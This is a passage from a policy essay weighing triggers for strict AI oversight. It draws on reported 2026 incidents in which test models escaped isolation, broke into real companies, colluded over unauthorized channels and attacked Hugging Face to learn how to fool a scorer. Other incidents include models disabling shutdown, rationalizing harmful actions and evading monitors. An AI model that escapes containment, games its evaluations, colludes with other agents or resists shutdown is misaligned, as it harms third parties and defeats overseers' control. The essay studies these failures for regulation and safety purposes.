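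Defenders reply that the thesis predicts kinds of strategy, not exact moves. *Instrumental convergence*, an online explanation of the idea, compares this with finding a huge alien machine. People could tell that somebody had designed it for a purpose, even if they didn't know what the purpose was. That is a fair answer, but a useful prediction also has to specify when the behaviour should appear. One testable version would be that models with long, open-ended tasks interfere with shutdown more often than equally capable models with short ones.

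80,000 Hours reports that in some controlled tests, models disabled their own shutdown mechanisms, without anyone suggesting it, because a shutdown would have kept them from finishing a task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in May 2026 that models cheated more often on harder tasks. It also noted that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of a model trying to undermine human control or gain long-term power. These findings are evidence that models derive subgoals that last as long as a task, but they leave open whether models will develop the lasting pursuit of power that Omohundro described.

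The value of a goal-formation trigger depends on both disputes:

| | Final goals stay fixed | Final goals can change |
|---|---|---|
| **Most goals give a capable system reason to resist control** | An assigned goal is enough for a catastrophe, and the trigger never fires | Assigned goals are dangerous too, so the trigger catches only some dangerous systems |
| **Few goals do** | The danger comes from harmful goals that people assign or training instils, and the trigger never fires | The trigger helps if new goals tend to be more harmful than the old ones |

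The trigger does best in the bottom right-hand corner. To rely on it there, supporters would have to reject instrumental convergence, the most developed argument that an AI with an ordinary goal could become impossible to stop. They would also need a reason to expect the goals a system chose to be worse than the goals people gave it.

### Learned goals and goals without a stopping point

The self-set-goal view is stronger for goals that nobody chose. 80,000 Hours describes an AI that researchers trained to win a simple racing game. During training, a shiny coin always lay along the route, and the AI learned to go for the coin. When the coin appeared off the shortest route, the AI kept veering towards it and sometimes lost the race. In his August interview, Hinton gave a more worrying example of a chatbot that learns lying is acceptable from being trained to give wrong answers.

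If a far more capable system learned a final goal in this way, the goal could survive a change of instructions, as the shop agent's flattery did. By the argument for fixed goals, the system would also have reason to resist retraining. Supporters of the trigger fear something close to this, but it doesn't require the system to invent a goal. MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, gives a central place in *The Problem* (2024) to the claim that such systems are very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

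A learned goal forms during training, before anyone uses the system. A trigger that applied only when a deployed system adopted a new objective would therefore come too late, and testing would have to start during training. In the racing game, the researchers could expose the mistake by moving the coin. With a general-purpose model, thousands of things accompanied success in training, and testers don't know in advance which of them to vary.

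Goals without a stopping point are a different problem, because people assign them all the time. "Raise sales" never ends, while "deliver this milk" does. Even a goal that sounds limited may not be. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips and which then keeps checking that it really has. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt and each check removes nine-tenths of whatever doubt remains:

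| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.009 |

If checking doesn't count against the agent's goal, another check is always worth making, so the agent can always use more resources. But if each check counts against its goal as much as 0.05 percentage points of doubt, the agent stops after two checks.

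An overseer can look for this kind of danger in an instruction before the system starts work. The shopkeeper could tell her agent to raise sales by 10% before Christmas, spend no more than $500 and then stop. Even with such limits, 80,000 Hours warns, a highly capable system might pursue broader aims to do a narrow job better. The deadline also wouldn't apply to anything the model had learned to pursue in training.

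## What the 2026 break-ins by AI models show about each trigger

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. The companies had asked the models to attack practice targets, but nobody had asked them to attack real ones. The incidents look much more like what supporters of the goal-formation trigger fear than Robodebt does. They are also a good test of the rival triggers, because both companies published enough detail to work out which triggers would have fired, and when.

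### Four exercises that reached the real internet

Anthropic's incidents all happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer in a made-up scenario and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the text. The models did have internet access, because of a configuration mistake in the exercises, which an outside firm had built. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the firm knew about the mistake.

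| Model | How it came to attack a real target | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It treated the real internet as part of a simulation | It published a malicious program, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | It downloaded users' data and deleted an account |
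| An internal research model | It couldn't reach its target and looked for others | It got into one company's system, then stopped when it recognized that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |

Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task" in the four incidents. Each model was still looking for the hidden text, so breaking into an outside system was a derived subgoal. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, which a system pursuing its own goal would be unlikely to do.

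Anthropic instead blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognized such evidence only three times. This gap helped change Anthropic's mind about what its models had believed. Recklessness means being willing to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this.

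To see how common such behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted area. It counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

These rates probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often models face an impossible task and unclear limits in real work. The newer models also did severe harm only when their reasoning correctly described the situation as simulated.

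Another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, did severe harm in only 12% of runs, although it had the same kind of assignment and surroundings as Mythos 5. A trigger based on the origin of goals or on permissions would treat the two models alike, and only a test of how they behave would tell them apart.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was much larger. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a security test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they found ways to communicate. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were impossible. 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198.

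In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on the agents' reasoning, which they studied on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They count about 1,200 agents that communicated without permission, about 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and compromised part of OpenAI's research systems.

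The attack was indirectly connected to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

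Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. But more than 90% of those active on the shared channel at the time joined in, often after acknowledging that it was outside their task. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

The attack is fairly easy to classify as a derived subgoal of getting a passing score. But pursuing the score by any means is probably a learned goal. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, which a faked pass would not have shown. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour.

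### Help that brought the helper no benefit

The agents' treatment of one another is harder to classify. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents usually shared discoveries, even when this had no clear benefit for their own task. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own run and any chance of passing, so that the others could learn from them. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators didn't notice any agents benefiting from the shared work without contributing.

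Much of this could be a derived subgoal. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the scorer, and hundreds of agents were more likely than one to find a way. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as mentioning helping other agents, empowering the group or returning favours. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

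But self-interest can't explain why an agent would end its own run, since it would no longer be there to use the results. Some of the volunteers reasoned that they had already ruined their own chances, which means they had little to lose by helping but doesn't explain why they helped.

Somebody could reply that even these agents served an assigned goal, because OpenAI had assigned the other agents their tasks. A goal-formation rule would have to specify whether adopting a goal assigned to another agent counts as forming a new one. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent started spending her money to raise sales at the shop next door. A person had assigned that goal to the neighbour's agent, but the shopkeeper would still think her own agent had gone wrong.

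A learned goal better explains the volunteers' behavior. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work and communicate, and it believes the unauthorized communication began as a generalization from that training. Such communication also became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. Hundreds of agents running on the same few models behaved in similar ways, and a shared habit explains that more easily than hundreds of separate decisions.

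An Anthropic experiment offers some indirect support. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that rewarded cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models never did. The result suggests that training can instil a willingness to attack, but it doesn't show that training instilled the willingness to help.

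The case for a self-set goal is that agents invented the group's joint projects during the test. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which others sometimes divided further. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident and says that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task. No person assigned these projects, and if an agent gave up its own run, they served no goal a person had given it.

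Even so, nearly all the projects were about getting past the same test, so they were much closer to the assignment than the history of shop signs was to selling things. Most likely, the agents had learned to help one another and then derived particular projects from the goal of passing. Outsiders don't know how broad the instructions were, which is partly why they can't rule out that the agents set these goals themselves. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

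The classification is useful for deciding on repairs even if it makes a poor trigger. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" drove each serious incident and how training produced them. If agents cheat because their tasks are impossible, the company can fix the tasks or reward agents for stopping. If agents have learned to follow other agents, they need different training. OpenAI says it is now working on both.

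### Which triggers would have fired

| Trigger | Anthropic's incidents | OpenAI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Self-set goals | No | Only if the joint projects count as self-set, and then from about 9 July |
| Open-endedness | No | No |
| Action scope as declared | No | No |
| Action scope as it really was | Yes, before the first action | Yes, from late May |

A trigger based on self-set goals would have missed all four of Anthropic's incidents. In OpenAI's case, it might have fired on 9 July, when the large joint projects took shape. By then the agents were already online, and on the same day one of them took over an application on another company's cloud platform. Two days' warning could have prevented the 11 July break-in at Hugging Face, but only if somebody had been reading the agents' reasoning at the time. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

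A trigger that also counted learned goals could have fired earlier, while unauthorized communication was becoming more common in training. But an overseer wouldn't have needed to decide whether the communication reflected a goal, because agents that were supposed to work alone were contacting one another, which was enough reason to investigate.

The open-endedness trigger wouldn't have fired because both companies were running fixed exercises with a fixed standard of success. OpenAI's agents, taken as a group, might have met the definition over a short period, since they kept inventing new projects and building on earlier ones for several days. But OpenAI had set them up as separate agents, so nobody would have assessed them as a group until the group existed.

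Whether a capability trigger would have helped depends on when its duties began. Companies run tests like these to find out which safeguards a model needs, so they may switch some safeguards off during them. Duties that begin only at release come too late for a dangerous test, and they would never apply to OpenAI's main model, which the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI has since closed part of this gap by monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

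The action-scope trigger gives opposite answers depending on whether it uses what the agents were permitted to do or what they were able to do. None of these agents was permitted to touch anything outside its exercise, so a regulator reading their permissions would have put them in the lowest category, alongside the research agent that can only write reports into a folder. But Anthropic's models could reach the internet from the start, and OpenAI's agents first reached it on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

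### When the declared reach is wrong

A mistake about reach can remove existing protections from a dangerous system, as well as leave it without extra oversight. Both companies had switched off protections that they use in their public products, which Anthropic says is safe only if the test is properly contained. A scope rule carries a similar risk because it relaxes oversight when a system's declared reach is small.

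A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shows why an accurate declaration matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. An action-scope trigger would have fired before the test began, without anyone having to discover a hidden connection. The model would still have needed effective limits, because identifying the risk would not have prevented the actions.

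The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents also had different causes. In Anthropic's exercises, the internet connection was open, and an engineer could have discovered this by trying to load a web page. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but its agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. A less capable model in the same environment might not have escaped, so what the agents could reach depended on their skill as well as their permissions.

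This weakens one of the main advantages of the action-scope trigger. In the earlier comparison of six systems, it was the only trigger that the isolated research system did not set off. That is an advantage only if the isolation would hold against that particular model. A computer that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, so an inspector needs to know something about a model's abilities before accepting that its reach is small.

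Reach also depends on how many agents are running. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, an inspector who watches 100 runs has about a 99% chance of seeing no escapes. If the company then launches 30,000 runs, there is about a 95% chance of at least one escape. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found a way out told others, so a single success could extend the reach of many. A rule that assessed each agent separately would miss this added reach.

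Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. A scope rule can still work, but it has to require proof of isolation. Singapore's framework already recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment. Anthropic now goes further and asks outside testers to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment. It also asks them to check the configuration before every evaluation.

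Anthropic also recommends giving a model instructions about its limits. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open. "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model may use it to explain away what it sees. When researchers replayed parts of Opus 4.7's run, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate, but a notice that access wasn't permitted cut it to about 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

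However, instructions can become less effective as a model takes more steps. At points close to Mythos 5's harmful actions, researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to access. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps. These runs lasted for hours and could involve more than a thousand steps, so an instruction at the beginning is a weak substitute for blocking the connection.

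Checking each action as it happens is better, but the checker also has to know what is in scope, because an attack on a practice target and an attack on a real company can involve identical commands. Anthropic tested Claude Code's automated checker on three of the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the checker had instructions to allow.

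Testers can also give models less reason to look for a way out. Anthropic tells testers to confirm that every task has a solution. OpenAI's unsolved tasks show why, as does the early version of Opus 4.6, which kept working only because its command for giving up had failed. A working way to stop would have been easy to provide and might have prevented that incident.

Finally, someone has to act when a system's actual reach changes. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on. A trigger based on actual reach would have fired in May only if a report of unexpected access had automatically led to stricter oversight. OpenAI now expects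 staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Treating every capable agent as connected to the internet until someone proves otherwise would cause many false alarms. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 runs in which it thought a model could have got online, and found break-ins in six. Requiring human approval for every action in those runs would have made testing almost impossible. But checking the connection before each run, and ending the run if the model unexpectedly got online, would have been a light burden.

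## Whether anyone can tell that a system has formed its own goal

Nobody has a test for whether a model has formed its own goal that is comparable to checking whether it is online by trying to load a web page. A trigger is of little use if no one can tell when a system has met it. The evidence is hard to collect and interpret, and researchers disagree about what to look for.

### What would count as the system's own goal

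Bengio's definition counts derived subgoals, so every agent that makes a plan has goals of its own. A definition that counts only new final goals may never apply to any system, because an agent that judges each change by its current goals would rarely adopt a different final goal.

Counting only self-set goals avoids the first extreme, but an inspector must then prove that the goal serves nothing a person assigned. Suppose the shopkeeper asks her agent why it is researching the history of shop signs, and it answers that the history would make a good page for the website and bring in customers. That could be the real reason or an afterthought, and the directory of old photographs is consistent with either. A developer who wanted to avoid the trigger could find a similar link to an assigned goal for almost any project.

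Final goals and subgoals can also look identical. As long as more money helps sales, the shop agent and an agent that wants money for its own sake will both ask for a larger budget.

People also disagree about what it means to have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps predict what it will do. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view of AI risk. It thinks the risk depends on whether systems behave as though they were pursuing an objective, not on whether they have goals in a deep psychological sense.

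Predicting a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal is enough for deciding whether to worry about the system, but it makes a poor legal test. It would cover a thermostat, whose behaviour is easy to predict by assuming it wants the room at 20 degrees. This method also works best when the observer already has a good idea of the system's goal. People have that for chess programs, but for a large network trained on a vast amount of text, many different goals may fit everything it has done so far.

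A stricter account from the AI safety literature separates what designers or training selected a system to do from what the system itself is aiming at. Ants keep complicated societies going because evolution gave them the right instincts, and no ant needs to have this as its aim. On this account, a system pursues goals of its own to the extent that it:

- understands that it is part of the world and affects it;
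- considers many possible plans, including long ones;
- chooses between plans by their outcomes;
- takes distant and long-term effects into account;
- works as a whole towards the plan it judges best;
- changes its plan when circumstances change.

All six are matters of degree. A calculator probably has none of them, while a satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little of the third. The account has no threshold for how much of each is enough.

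An inspector using Dennett's approach would say that a share-trading program has a goal, because we can predict its trades by assuming that it wants profit. One using the stricter account might disagree, because the program has no conception of itself and makes no long-term plans. Even if both agreed that it had a goal, they would still have to find out where the goal came from, since a person could assign a goal to an agent with all six abilities. Four kinds of evidence might help them find out.

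### Tracing an objective back to an instruction

The simplest test is to search the record for the instruction behind each of the system's actions. The shop agent's request for a larger advertising budget traces back to "raise sales" in one step. If the record is complete, this test can show that a goal was assigned or derived. It is much worse at showing that a goal was self-set, because there are several reasons an inspector might fail to find an instruction.

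80,000 Hours describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview was told to escape a restricted environment and email a safety researcher, Sam Bowman. It did both, and it also posted details of its escape on several public websites, which nobody had told it to do. The model may have posted them to prove that the escape had worked, which would make the posting a derived subgoal. It may instead have learned in training to publicize its results, or it may have formed a goal of its own. A log of its actions would fit all three explanations.

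Tracing a learned goal back to its source in training is harder still. Anthropic tried to trace the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5 by examining its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples of biased reasoning during training, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. An outside inspector with less access would probably do no better.

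### Changing the instruction and watching what happens

To test whether the shop agent seeks money only to increase sales, an inspector could call off the sales drive and see whether the agent still asks for a larger budget. Changing the reward is less practical, because a trained model usually no longer receives one, and training it on a new reward would change the model the inspector wanted to examine.

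Researchers can run this kind of test on something that has already happened, using a method called resampling:

1. They take the record of a run and choose a point in it.
2. They edit what the model has read by that point, for example by changing an instruction or adding a piece of evidence.
3. They let the model continue from there many times. Another model can imitate the websites and other tools it tries to use.
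4. They compare how often it takes a certain action with and without the edit.

Anthropic did this with the internal research model that had broken into outside systems after its target shut down. The researchers added an instruction that the model could end a task that had become impossible, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. In reruns from the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up every time within four turns. From a later point, where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. This suggests that the search for other targets was a derived subgoal, because a model that wanted to break into computers as an end in itself would have had little reason to give up.

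Persistent behaviour is harder to interpret. Yue's agent kept deleting email because its software had lost her instruction to wait. Mythos 5 often disregarded a reminder of its limits after a few more steps, which Anthropic attributes to a kind of momentum. An inspector who treated persistence as proof of a self-set goal would have been wrong about Yue's agent and probably about Mythos 5.

If the behaviour stops, that doesn't prove much either, because the model may have recognized the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. But a model with a goal it expected people to remove would have a reason to stop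 pursuing the goal during the test.

Little information is available about how much this awareness changes behaviour, which is what matters. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post, complains that Anthropic's published report on Mythos 5.2 offers almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. According to the report, though, evidence from inside the model connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. These choices may have made the model look safer than it is, or may have been harmless.

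### Reading what the model writes

Current models usually write out some reasoning before they act. An inspector would have strong evidence of a self-set goal if this reasoning described a proposed project as one that nobody had asked for and that served no one's instructions. Reasoning that gives an innocent explanation is harder to interpret.

In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real companies because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. In September it withdrew the claim, saying that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said.

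Resampling helped to change its mind. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real, clearer signs of reality should have made it attack less. The researchers went back to the point where the model was about to commit to uploading its malicious program. They then added details that made the surroundings look more real, such as genuine security certificates, or more fake:

| Evidence added | How often the model said the target might be real | How often it acted outside its exercise |
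|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs that the target was real | 88% | About 45% |
| Signs that the target was fake | Almost never | About 45% |

The evidence changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on its actions. The result was similar at an earlier point in the run, before the model had done anything harmful.

Mythos 5 did change course when researchers added a line stating outright that the server was a live host on the public internet. It never went ahead with the upload by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. It may have needed near certainty before it would stop. The method also has weaknesses. The reruns began partway through, so the model may just have been continuing what it had already started, and Anthropic relied on AI graders that it couldn't check in every case.

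The same method gave a somewhat different result for the research model. In the original run, that model had stopped when it recognized a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, and never when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. This model's beliefs seem to have affected its behaviour, but it concluded much too rarely that the situation was real.

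Asking a model about its aims is no more reliable than reading its reasoning. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When asked this question after admitting some risk, the model retreated from the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

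The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about a separate incident in its own testing, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

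Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in open discussion would have reassured an inspector who relied on the reasoning, even though the reasoning had become less reliable evidence.

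The same could happen with goals. If a law imposed costly duties whenever a model wrote about an aim nobody had assigned, developers would have a reason to train the model not to write such passages, but the aims might remain. Developers could do this without meaning to deceive anyone, as Google did.

Automated monitors have the same problem. Anthropic tested new ones that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's reasoning. They would have caught every incident Anthropic analysed in depth except the one involving Mythos 5, where they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

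Reading a model's written reasoning is still worth doing, and it was how Anthropic first noticed much of what went wrong, but it may become less useful. The institute warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can work out a plan without writing it down could also form a goal without writing it down.

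### Looking inside the model

A running language model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers. If researchers could identify a goal from those numbers, they wouldn't need to rely on what the model writes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into sentences. The tool starts with two copies of the model. One is trained to describe the activations in words, and the other to rebuild them from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this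 in its output. Another Anthropic team, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), used a different technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and also found reasoning that never appeared in a model's output.

However, the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true. A description might help rebuild the numbers and still contain invented details, and Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes do contain them.

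The Mythos 5 investigation shows how open to interpretation this is. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly described its surroundings as simulated, but in 44 of those (19%), the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The researchers also examined 2,430 answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 103 of them, they found stable signs of rationalization, such as a description of the model as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic considers these results weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own.

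Even a perfect translation might not show where a goal came from. Suppose the tool reported that the shop agent was aiming to collect photographs of shop signs. The shopkeeper would know the goal, but not whether the agent expected the photographs to help sales or had learned in training to collect things for their own sake. To find out, researchers would need to know how the goal was connected to everything else the model had learned.

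That would require something closer to a complete account of how a model works, and two leading teams have moved away from seeking one. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A law that used these tools to decide which systems needed strict oversight would be relying on them as a primary defence.

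### Permissions and logs can be wrong too

Finding out what a system can do is much easier. A list of permissions might show that the shop agent can send email and spend up to $500, and its logs would show which emails it sent and what it bought.

But records of access can be badly wrong. The models in Anthropic's break-ins were told they were offline when they had internet access. Anthropic's first search for such mistakes missed a set of transcripts in which models had also had access. It found them in August while collecting files for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. For seven months, anyone relying on the company's records would have thought the January exercise was isolated from the internet.

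Still, people could find and correct this mistake. Once somebody looked at the right transcripts, there was no serious doubt that the model had been online. Anthropic's researchers had the full record of the Mythos 5 run, the model itself and tools for looking inside it, but still couldn't say with confidence what the model had believed. Finding out where a goal came from would probably be at least as hard.

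Action scope can also be hard to determine, because an agent's reach depends partly on its skill. OpenAI found this when its agents escaped through unknown flaws. But an inspector can test a barrier by having the model try to get past it. If the model gets through, the inspector knows the barrier won't hold, though a failed attempt doesn't prove it secure. No test for self-set goals shows as clearly whether a system has formed one.

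### A rule for something hard to measure

Someone who favours the goal-formation trigger could object that regulators should not ignore a system's goals just because its permissions are easier to check. If a capable system adopted a harmful goal that nobody could withdraw, that goal might be the most important fact about it, however poor the available tests were.

The objection is right that goal formation matters, but that doesn't make it the right trigger for strict oversight. Criminal law has a similar problem with intent, since it matters enormously whether a killing was deliberate, and courts have to infer that from what the accused did and said. But governments restrict nearly everyone's access to explosives without waiting for evidence of bad intent. Intent matters mostly when a court decides how to respond to something that has already happened.

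Under a comparable rule for AI, evidence that a system had formed its own goal would increase its oversight, but a lack of evidence would never reduce it. Suppose the available tests detect half of the systems with self-set goals. If strict oversight depended on those tests alone, the other half would escape it. But if a rule based on access already covered dangerous systems, it would still limit what the undetected ones could do.

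Fairly weak evidence could then be enough to start an investigation, as long as the first steps were light. If the shop agent began an unexplained project, its operator might have to keep the full record, including the original instructions, and rerun the agent from the point where the project began. The operator could also suspend any permissions that only the project needed. A heavier response, such as withdrawing a model from use, would require several kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion.

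In serious cases, outsiders would need enough access to challenge the developer's explanation. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement is voluntary, but a law could require similar access after a serious incident. Such access would be especially useful when the developer's first account relied on the model's statements about itself.

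The rule would also have to avoid punishing developers for what their models write, because fining them for every suspicious passage would encourage them to get rid of the passages. Google doesn't penalize the content of a model's reasoning for the same reason, and cites its accidental penalty as an example. Fines for deleting transcripts or failing to report a suspicious project would instead give companies a reason to keep the evidence.
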